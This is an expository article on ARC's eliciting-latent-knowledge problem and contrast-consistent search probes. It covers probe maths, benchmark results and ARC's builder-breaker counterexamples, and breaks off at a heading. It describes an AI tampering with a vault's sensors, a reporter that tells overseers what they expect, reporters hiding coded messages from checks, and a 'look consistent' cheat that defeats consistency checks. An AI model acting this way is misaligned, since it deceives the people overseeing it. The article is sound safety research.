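# Contrast-consistent search and ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge

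## What a language model represents and how a probe reads it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems aligned with human intentions. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS searches inside a language model for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, and it needs no examples that a person has marked true or false. Both ELK and CCS concern how to recover the right information from a model that holds it, even though the model's output may be false.

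Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes an imagined exchange in which someone asks an advanced language model what happens if you break a mirror, and the model answers that you get seven years of bad luck. When the person then asks whether that is true, the model answers that it is a superstition. The model gives the first answer because it continues text in the most usual way, and text about broken mirrors usually goes on to mention bad luck, not because it is ignorant. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model has and uses internally, whether or not its outputs state it.

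Burns and colleagues attribute false output to what developers train models to do. A model that learns to imitate human writing will reproduce human misconceptions, as with the mirror. If developers reward a chatbot for engagement, it may learn to produce text that is compelling but false. If they reward answers that human raters approve of, it may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. Because these problems come from the training objective, Burns and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve them. The problem with raters could well grow, since human checking becomes less effective as tasks become more complex.

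### Activations, layers and directions

A language model computes its answer in many steps, and anyone who has the model's files can inspect the steps before the answer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers that the previous layer computed for a token into a new list. These lists are the model's *activations*, or hidden states. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. In models of this type, each position draws only on the text up to that point. Researchers therefore usually take the activations at the last token of a statement, which can draw on the whole statement.

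Those 4,096 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed list of weights, one per coordinate. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which measures how far the point lies along the direction.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that does this and then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

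$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which turns large positive sums into values near 1 and large negative sums into values near 0. Suppose a network had only two numbers per token, and a probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. With invented activations for three statements it would give:

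| Statement | Activation | Weighted sum | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−0.5, 1.0) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Munich is in Germany | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The two true statements sit at different points but get the same score, because the difference between them (the country, say) lies at right angles to the probe's direction and does not affect the score. If a model's true and false statements fall on opposite sides like this across many topics, researchers call the direction a *truth direction*. Poulis and colleagues use that name simply for the weight list $w$ of a probe fitted at a given layer.

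### Fitting a probe with labels and without

In *supervised* training, the researcher labels a few hundred statements with the correct answer ("true" or "false"), runs them through the model, records the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the probe applies a sigmoid to its linear score, this is logistic regression. The language model's weights don't change during this training.

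Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe to see what each layer contributes. They found that the classes became easier to separate linearly at every layer towards the output, and attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to separate them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't force its last layer to separate true from false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated plain truths from plain falsehoods with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, well before the last layer. In later layers, the information either disappears or stops being linearly separable.

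*Unsupervised* training uses no labels. The researcher has only the activations and hopes they have some structure, such as two clusters, that matches true and false. CCS adds a logical constraint. It completes each question with each of two opposite answers, then looks for a direction that gives the two completions confident probabilities adding to one. Only the fitting is unsupervised. Burns and colleagues still used the correct answers to score the result, and they treated a supervised logistic regression on the same activations as a ceiling.

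Either kind of probe depends on computation the model has already done. Burns and colleagues say the model must be able to evaluate whether the input is true and must actually do so while processing it. They could not say precisely when a model meets both conditions.

### Accuracy, ranking and the model's own answer

The natural baseline for a probe is the model's own answer. *Zero-shot* answering means asking the model a question with no worked examples in the prompt and taking the answer to which it gives the higher probability. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot answering on datasets in which each of two answers was correct half the time. Random guessing would score 50% on these datasets, so *accuracy*, the share of questions answered correctly, should be judged by its distance from 50%.

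One weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the cut-off. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies all four as true and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, even though it ranks both true statements above both false ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in some papers), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The probe in this example has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly everything backwards, so reversing its scores would make it an excellent classifier.

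Probes can rank true and false sentences backwards. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 on the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of that form. On sentences containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored an AUROC of about 0. They had picked up a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. The probes generalized to negated sentences only towards the middle of the network. A high score on the kind of sentence a probe was fitted to is therefore weak evidence that the probe reads truth.

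A model can answer inaccurately even when its output probabilities rank the answers well, which can make it look as if it were hiding something. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, as half of them did. The model answered YES every time, for an accuracy of exactly 50%, while a supervised probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument absent from the probe's training data. The model's output probabilities already contained most of this information. The margin between the scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but it favored YES on every question. Moving a single threshold raised the model's accuracy to 81%.

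A fair test compares a probe with the model's output probabilities, using a sensible cut-off. Beating only the model's bare answers shows little. Burns and colleagues made such an adjustment in 2022 by shifting the zero-shot cut-off until the model gave each answer half the time, which raised its accuracy by about 5%.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the degree to which it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The model has *hidden knowledge* if some score computed from its internals ranks the answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities. On about 1,700 factual questions, a linear classifier trained on the activations of three open models beat the best output-based score by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model.

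Villuri and colleagues distrust evidence from set-ups in which the model writes its own free-form answers. When they tried one, a classifier using ten features of the answer text did at least as well as probes on the activations when both were applied to new data. How much a model knows beyond what its output probabilities reveal is an open question, and the answer seems to vary a good deal between models and tasks.

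### Why labels are the difficulty

All the supervised probes above worked on questions whose answers people know, but ELK concerns questions that people cannot answer reliably. Christiano and colleagues want to ask a model about situations in which humans cannot tell what is going on, and they point out that nobody can produce reliable training data for such questions, because human labellers would often get them wrong. One can train a probe on easy questions and hope that it also works on hard ones. But on easy questions the correct answer is also the one a human would give, so a probe that predicts human opinion fits the labels as well as one that reads the model's knowledge. Astral Codex Ten explains that mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because a single wrong label counts against the rule "tell the truth" and in favour of "tell the questioner what he thinks is the truth".

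Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured how far such an ambiguity can mislead. The models played a game that required them to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu applied such a probe to rival trials, using a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to answer falsely on all of them. The probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 at the last layer. Someone who took it for a truth probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth, but a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

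The second probe had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt stated the bit, it may have been reading a retained copy of the input. The larger obstacle for ELK is that this remedy needs labelled examples where the two candidate answers differ. These are easy to produce in a toy game but unavailable for questions that no human can answer.

Unsupervised methods are appealing because training a probe without human labels does not directly teach it to reproduce human mistakes. The probe will still track some feature of the activations, however, and without labels the researcher lacks the most obvious way to steer it to the right one.

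### True, known and believed answers

Suppose a language model is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The *true* answer is no, because the capital is Canberra. The answer *a human would give* depends on the human, and many would say yes. The answer the model *knows* follows from the information it holds and uses, which may match the truth, the common mistake or neither. If the model has absorbed the mistake, a probe that read its knowledge perfectly would answer yes and be marked wrong on an accuracy test. A probe that read human opinion would be marked right wherever people are right. Accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, and researchers have no separate key for what a model knows. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and uses "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a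 model's weights.

A successful probe shows that someone can decode the information from the model's activations. It does not show whether the model's later computation uses that information, a limit Jayabahu acknowledges in his own results.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have *beliefs*. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a short argument that they do: models seem to know things, and knowledge is a kind of belief. It also gives the objection that a system can represent something without believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, found that the field had no rigorous account of what a belief in a model would be, and proposed conditions for one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one inferred number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's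 responses to 16 different prompts. It predicted them well for highly capable models and much less well for weaker ones. This supports using the concept of belief to predict what models do, at least in the three domains they tried, but it does not show where in the activations to look for beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

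The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its report on 14 December 2021, according to the forum topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. ARC then invited outsiders to submit solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. By July 2022, Astral Codex Ten was explaining the problem to general readers. Burns and colleagues published CCS in December 2022 and cited ARC's report as related work.

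## ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for any person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is the *predictor*, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

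A search through enough complicated plans may turn up one that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. The predicted video looks fine, so the plan gets a high rating. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the lens. This can work even if the AI isn't fooled, because a plan that helps the thief gets the same rating as one that stops him.

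Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra cameras. These would make tampering harder, but a capable enough system might get round them too, and they don't want to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They start instead from the predictor's computation. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, some part of that computation must reflect the tampering. They therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

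### Why two reporters get the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and train the reporter to match their answers. Some scenes can include tampering, as long as people can easily spot it. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that such a reporter would also answer honestly about harder scenes, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

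To see how this could fail, they assume that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. One variable might be the voltage on a wire, and another might be whether the diamond is in the room. Given the actions and the first part of the video, the predictor works out probabilities for all the other variables, including the second part of the video. They assume that humans also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables.

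A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the human's variables. Suppose the predictor stores what is at each point in space, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching value. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a human who saw them would believe.

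The direct translator computes some function $T(z)$ of the predictor's internal state $z$, and the human simulator computes a function $H(v,a)$ of the whole video $v$ and the actions $a$. The people who label the training scenes see only the video and the actions, so their labels are also $H(v,a)$. The human simulator therefore always matches the labels. The direct translator matches them wherever the people are right, and the training scenes are simple enough for people to label correctly.

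| Scene | In training? | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door shuts and stops the robber | Yes | Diamond is there | There | There |
| The robber walks out with the diamond on camera | Yes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The robber tapes a crude photo over the lens | Yes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The AI installs a fake by a method no human can follow | No | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

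The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the training data can't include with a correct label, and both have a training loss of zero. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce this loss, so nothing in the data leads it to one reporter rather than the other. Labelling errors would favour the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set them aside, since the two losses are equal even with perfect labels. If training produces the human simulator, the reporter is useless as a safeguard, because it gives a reassuring answer about any plan that fools the human.

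### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for breaking the tie by playing a game with two roles, both of which one researcher can play. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how the humans reason. The builder says which honest reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that it could produce instead. The builder may still object that the scenario is incoherent or implausible. If the objection fails, the strategy is rejected, even if the scenario is unlikely.

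The breaker must show that the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing, so they look for clear-cut cases. The question should be about something concrete, the answer should be plainly wrong, and the predictor should be using the relevant fact to make correct predictions. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a clear-cut case, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not.

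One way to break the tie is to collect better data. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and label the outcome herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. The direct translator's answer would match the operator's label, but the answer of a reporter that simulates the observer would not. The breaker replies with a better simulator, which works out what a human would conclude after checking all hundred weaknesses. This simulator fits every label the operator can produce, and fails only when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

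The builder can then supply AI assistants to teach the humans about transistors. The breaker replies that gradient descent may pick up some regularities with far less compute than any process that also explains them to people. ARC wants a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the predictor, so the humans would not learn some of the predictor's knowledge, and a simulator of the well-taught human would still fit all the labels.

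Christiano and colleagues conclude that data alone won't do, and turn to penalties on how the reporter works inside. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R,$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures disagreement with the labels, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since both reporters have the same $L_{\text{answers}}$, the one with the smaller $R$ wins.

Let $R$ measure complexity. For a large enough predictor, this penalty selects the human simulator over the direct translator. The translator only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, while the simulator has to contain an entire model of how humans reason about the world. But the size of that model is fixed, and the translation has no obvious upper limit, so it can become the more complex of the two. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as the fields that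 make up atoms, even "How many people are in the room?" needs a long definition.

An appendix works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The translator must store the full cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, whose length grows more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator when the objects are big enough.

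A penalty on computation time does better. The human simulator must reason through the human's Bayes net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. But looking things up in a huge predictor also takes time. In the counterexample, the training questions need only easy reasoning in the human's net, so the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the size of the predictor. Very hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help if neither reporter can answer them. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as much weaker than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever set of training questions for which answering honestly takes the least computation.

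### Consistency between answers

The strategies so far evaluate each answer separately. The ELK report also proposes comparing answers across different inputs, which is the closest it comes to the idea behind CCS. Suppose two scenes have nearly identical actions and video, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering in that scene and denies it in the other is probably a human simulator, which gives the most convincing answer for each scene without making the answers consistent. If the trainers pick the scenes to compare at random, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other answers it has to match. Christiano and colleagues liken this to a result in complexity theory that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning several witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one.

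In ARC's worked example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him, which happens 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, the vault tampers with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. Sometimes the vault's actions have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeated access to one place in memory. The predictor has learned that X often leads to tampering, so when X is present it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. The humans notice X but don't see why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about half of the cases with X, either because the vault stopped the robber or because it tampered with the sensors.

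When the human simulator gets a video of a safe-looking diamond, it assigns equal probability to tampering and a successful defence, since a human thinks them equally likely. Over all the cases with X, it gives a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering and 1% for a safe diamond, with no such negative correlation. A penalty on such negative correlations would therefore count against the human simulator.

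The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter can learn to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that the trainers would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They point out that in practice people also use other assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories.

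The cheat must also use little computation, or the direct translator would have the advantage. To know which correlations to fake, the reporter must find out where the human's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker avoids this by imagining a model of intermediate size, say twice as large as the human's net when the predictor is a trillion times as large. The reporter can use this model to find the human's errors with little computation. A cheat of this kind would even score as more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check may well give honest reporting a large computational advantage.

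ARC says little about how to define consistency in general. Its simplest example is agreement with probabilities that humans already know, such as how likely a block is to stay where it is from one moment to the next. ARC puts off making this precise because, even with a check that the honest reporter passed perfectly, it wouldn't know how to turn that check into a training method. The approach that excites ARC most is to ask *why* a reporter is consistent. The direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor's internal structure does, and the human simulator's because it searches for stories that fit. ARC says it can't yet define a "reason" or explain how an algorithm would use one.

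None of these checks compares the answer to a question with the answer to its negation. In the pseudocode for the proposal, the reporter picks one value from an exhaustive list for each sampled future, and the program counts how often the reporter picks each value. The resulting probabilities automatically add to one for any reporter, so the constraint that CCS imposes on its probe would not distinguish an honest reporter from a dishonest one.

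### The contests of early 2022

ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Under its published rules, a proposal had to survive all the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve ELK. ARC advised against relying on better data or on penalties for the reporter's behaviour alone. It said the "most plausible surprise" in that area would be a reliable way of making the training loss computationally hard to cheat, and gave consistency checks as an example.

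In the first round, which covered proposals that arrived before 14 January, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid 8 of those people a total of $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. That total seems to include the first round, since several winners appear in both lists. Nobody won the $50,000 offered for a proposal that was especially promising or took a new idea to break. ARC had already considered most of the approaches submitted, and said it had underestimated how much they would converge.

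The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, such as one that guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. True answers should carry useful information about those activations. But the reporter could also hide a coded message in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions humans have no view on. Some entrants limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another, which makes hiding a message much harder. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could always change some details without contradicting its other answers. It could encode its message in claims about the far side of the moon, for example, or about whether tampering has occurred.

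Another winning idea was to require that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. For example, a thief might put a false screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator answers much the same way throughout, while the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to measure how small a change is. The natural measure is the distance between the predictor's activations, but a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning.

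Other winning proposals would limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read, since the truth about the diamond should be available before the full video is. The ELK report had given a counterexample to a similar idea. A robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. At that point the predictor may not have computed whether he will steal it, but it is already clear that the humans will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that reads only part of the predictor can therefore determine what people will believe before it can determine what is true. The remaining prizes went to proposals for compressing the predictor's state, for testing what happens when someone alters that state, and for training a sequence of reporters.

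### The objection to a worst-case standard

Many of these counterexamples look far-fetched, and Astral Codex Ten warned readers that they might seem nitpicky or bizarre. Two serious doubts underlie that reaction. Perhaps no method can meet the standard, in which case we learn little about a method's value when it fails. And a counterexample built from Bayes nets shows that a failure is conceivable, but not how often it would occur in networks that people train.

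ARC conceded much of this. It wrote in its contest rules that such situations may or may not come up in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He and his co-authors also shared some of the doubts of machine-learning researchers who had complained to them that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback.

ARC kept the standard mainly because a method that works on today's models may depend on people being able to outsmart them, and could stop working soon after people no longer can. If progress is fast, there may be no clear warning and little time to find a replacement. The standard also speeds up research, since refuting a strategy on paper takes far less time than running an experiment. ARC defends the use of Bayes nets by arguing that it would be odd for a method to succeed on a messy real network and fail on such a simple one.

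This last argument is the weakest. A method could succeed on real networks because they share some convenient property that the breaker's imaginary ones lack, and only experiments can show whether real networks have it. Burns later ran such experiments, aiming at the average case instead of the worst. Christiano and colleagues would also use practical measures if someone handed them a powerful AI without warning. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering.

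They suggest that the convenient property might be a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could find such a neuron fairly easily, either by inspecting the network or by training a reporter with a strong preference for simplicity. The hard cases are those in which a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. They warn that even in the easy case, researchers might instead pick out a neuron that represents whether a *human thinks* the diamond is there. CCS assumes something close to the easy case, with a single direction instead of a single neuron, and it could likewise pick out a direction that represents what a human thinks.

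## Contrast-consistent search and its first benchmark results

Burns and colleagues base CCS on the rule that the answer to a clear-cut question can't be both "yes" and "no", so the probabilities of the two answers should add to one. They expect few features inside a language model other than truth to satisfy this rule, so they hope that a direction that satisfies it will represent truth.

### Contrast pairs and the subtraction of means

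To ask whether the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, the researcher writes the question out twice and ends one copy with "positive" and the other with "negative". These two texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, form a contrast pair. They differ only in the last word, and exactly one is true. Tasks with more than two possible answers need adapting. For news articles sorted into four topics, Burns and colleagues picked one wrong topic at random, listed it and the right topic in random order as choice 1 and choice 2, and ended the two texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2".

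The language model reads each text separately, and the researcher records the activation at the last token, which gives $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. These activations differ because the texts end in different words and because only one of the texts is true. The final word probably accounts for most of the raw difference, according to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). That would ruin the search, because a probe that only recognised the last word could give every text ending in "yes" a probability of 1 and every text ending in "no" a probability of 0. Its two probabilities would always add to one, with full confidence, but it would answer "yes" to every question.

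CCS therefore averages the activations of all the "yes" texts, averages those of all the "no" texts, and subtracts each group's mean from its members:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

A simplified picture shows why this helps. Suppose each activation is a sum of three parts: what the two texts share ($c_i$), the effect of the last word ($u$ for "yes", $w$ for "no"), and a truth effect $v$, which is added for a true text and subtracted for a false one. Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if the correct answer to question $i$ is "yes" and $-1$ if it is "no". Then

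$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = (u - w) + 2t_i v, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2(t_i - \bar t)\,v,$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of $t_i$ over all the questions. The effect of the last word has gone. If half the answers are "yes", then $\bar t = 0$ and the difference is $+2v$ or $-2v$, depending on the correct answer. If 99% of them are "yes", the difference is $+0.04v$ for those questions and $-3.96v$ for the rest, so a little noise could hide the evidence for "yes". If all of them are "yes", the subtraction removes the truth effect along with the word. Canavan and colleagues accordingly describe CCS as a method designed for balanced training sets. Burns and colleagues balanced theirs, which they could do because they had the labels.

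The subtraction removes only what is constant across pairs. If the two texts in a pair also differ in some other property, and the direction of that difference varies from question to question as it does for truth, the subtraction does not remove that property.

### The loss, in numbers

CCS then fits a linear probe with weights $\theta$ and constant $b$ to the centred activations:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

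Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add to one, and the confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
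|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gives (0.9, 0.2) nearly obeys the rule, and most of its small loss comes from the 0.2 assigned to the less likely answer. Both terms heavily penalise a probe that gives (0.9, 0.9), because it assigns a high probability of being true to both answers.

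With the consistency loss alone, outputs of (0.5, 0.5) would give zero loss. The probe could produce them for every question by setting all its weights to zero, but they would carry no information about the answers. With the confidence loss alone, (0, 0) would give zero loss, and the probe could produce it by making $b$ very negative and classifying every statement as false. Adding the two losses rules out both solutions.

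The confidence loss does more than rule out the (0.5, 0.5) solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well. The probes scored between 87% and 100% with both terms, between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem then blocked the (0.5, 0.5) solution without the confidence loss, by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing every direction along which the training data did not vary. The consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 74%.

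Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where the activations hardly vary. Every statement gets a weighted sum near zero there, which gives it a probability near 0.5. Two such probabilities add to about one whatever the statements mean. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, where consistency is harder to achieve by accident. It does so even when truth is not among the features that vary most. The confidence loss alone may have scored well partly because these probes had no constant $b$, and without $b$ a probe on centred activations can't classify every statement as false. But at least on these datasets, the consistency loss contributed less than the confidence loss.

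Because the probe is small, training is fast. Burns and colleagues start from random weights, train for 1,000 passes through the data, repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, so choosing between runs needs no labels. The starting weights can affect accuracy a good deal. Schouten and Bloem found that, over 30 random starts, accuracy stayed close to 99% on a dataset about the locations of cities, but averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry, Fallows and colleagues compared the directions that 20 CCS probes found on the same data. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.78, so there may be several directions with a low loss.

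### From two probabilities to an answer

After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. CCS averages them and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5. If $p(x^+)$ is 0.9 and $p(x^-)$ is 0.2, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8. Their average is 0.85, so CCS answers "yes".

Fry and colleagues point out that this step simplifies. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$. Since the sigmoid always increases and $b$ is the same for both texts, that happens exactly when

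$$\theta \cdot \left(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right) > 0.$$

CCS therefore only determines which of two completions scores higher. It outputs "yes" for a pair scoring (0.9, 0.8) and also for a pair scoring (0.2, 0.1), although the probe's scores, taken literally, mean that both completions are true in the first case and both are false in the second. High accuracy on contrast pairs does not show that the probe could classify a single statement. When Fry and colleagues plotted the activations of T5-base, a small text model, on a set of yes-no questions, the probe's 0.5 line did not cleanly separate the true statements from the false ones.

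They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. They trained one probe on the encoder of the question-answering model UnifiedQA, which reads the input, and another on its decoder, which writes the answer. On the same yes-no questions, the encoder probe looked far more confident, but its accuracy was only 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

Another problem is sign ambiguity, which means the researcher can't yet tell which completions the probe has marked as true. Reversing the sign of every weight and of $b$ turns each probability $p$ into $1-p$, so a pair that scored (0.9, 0.1) now scores (0.1, 0.9). The loss is 0.01 either way, but the answer changes from "yes" to "no". An unsupervised probe can therefore separate the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "yes".

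Burns and colleagues report that they scored each test set with both orientations of the probe and kept the higher accuracy, which requires the test labels. A probe that was right 30% of the time would therefore count as right 70% of the time, and no probe could score below 50%. Later work has continued this practice. Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher AUROC. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better orientation at the best layer, and CCS still scored only 67% on mathematics problems from GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA (questions chosen because people tend to answer them falsely) and 53% on Alpaca.

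This choice of orientation also raises the accuracy expected by chance. Coin flips on 400 questions would average about 52% if scored in the better of the two orientations. Probes with random weights do much better than that, and *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) recommends them as the baseline instead of 50%. In tests by Fry and colleagues on five datasets, CCS averaged 71.1%, which is 21 points above 50% but only 7 points above the random probes' average of 63.9%.

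In practice, a few labelled questions would settle the orientation. A probe that is right 71% of the time would match the labels on most of 21 questions about 98% of the time. This works only if the orientation stays the same on the questions of interest, but the probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to affirmative sentences ranked negated ones backwards in several layers.

### Orienting the probe with conjunctions

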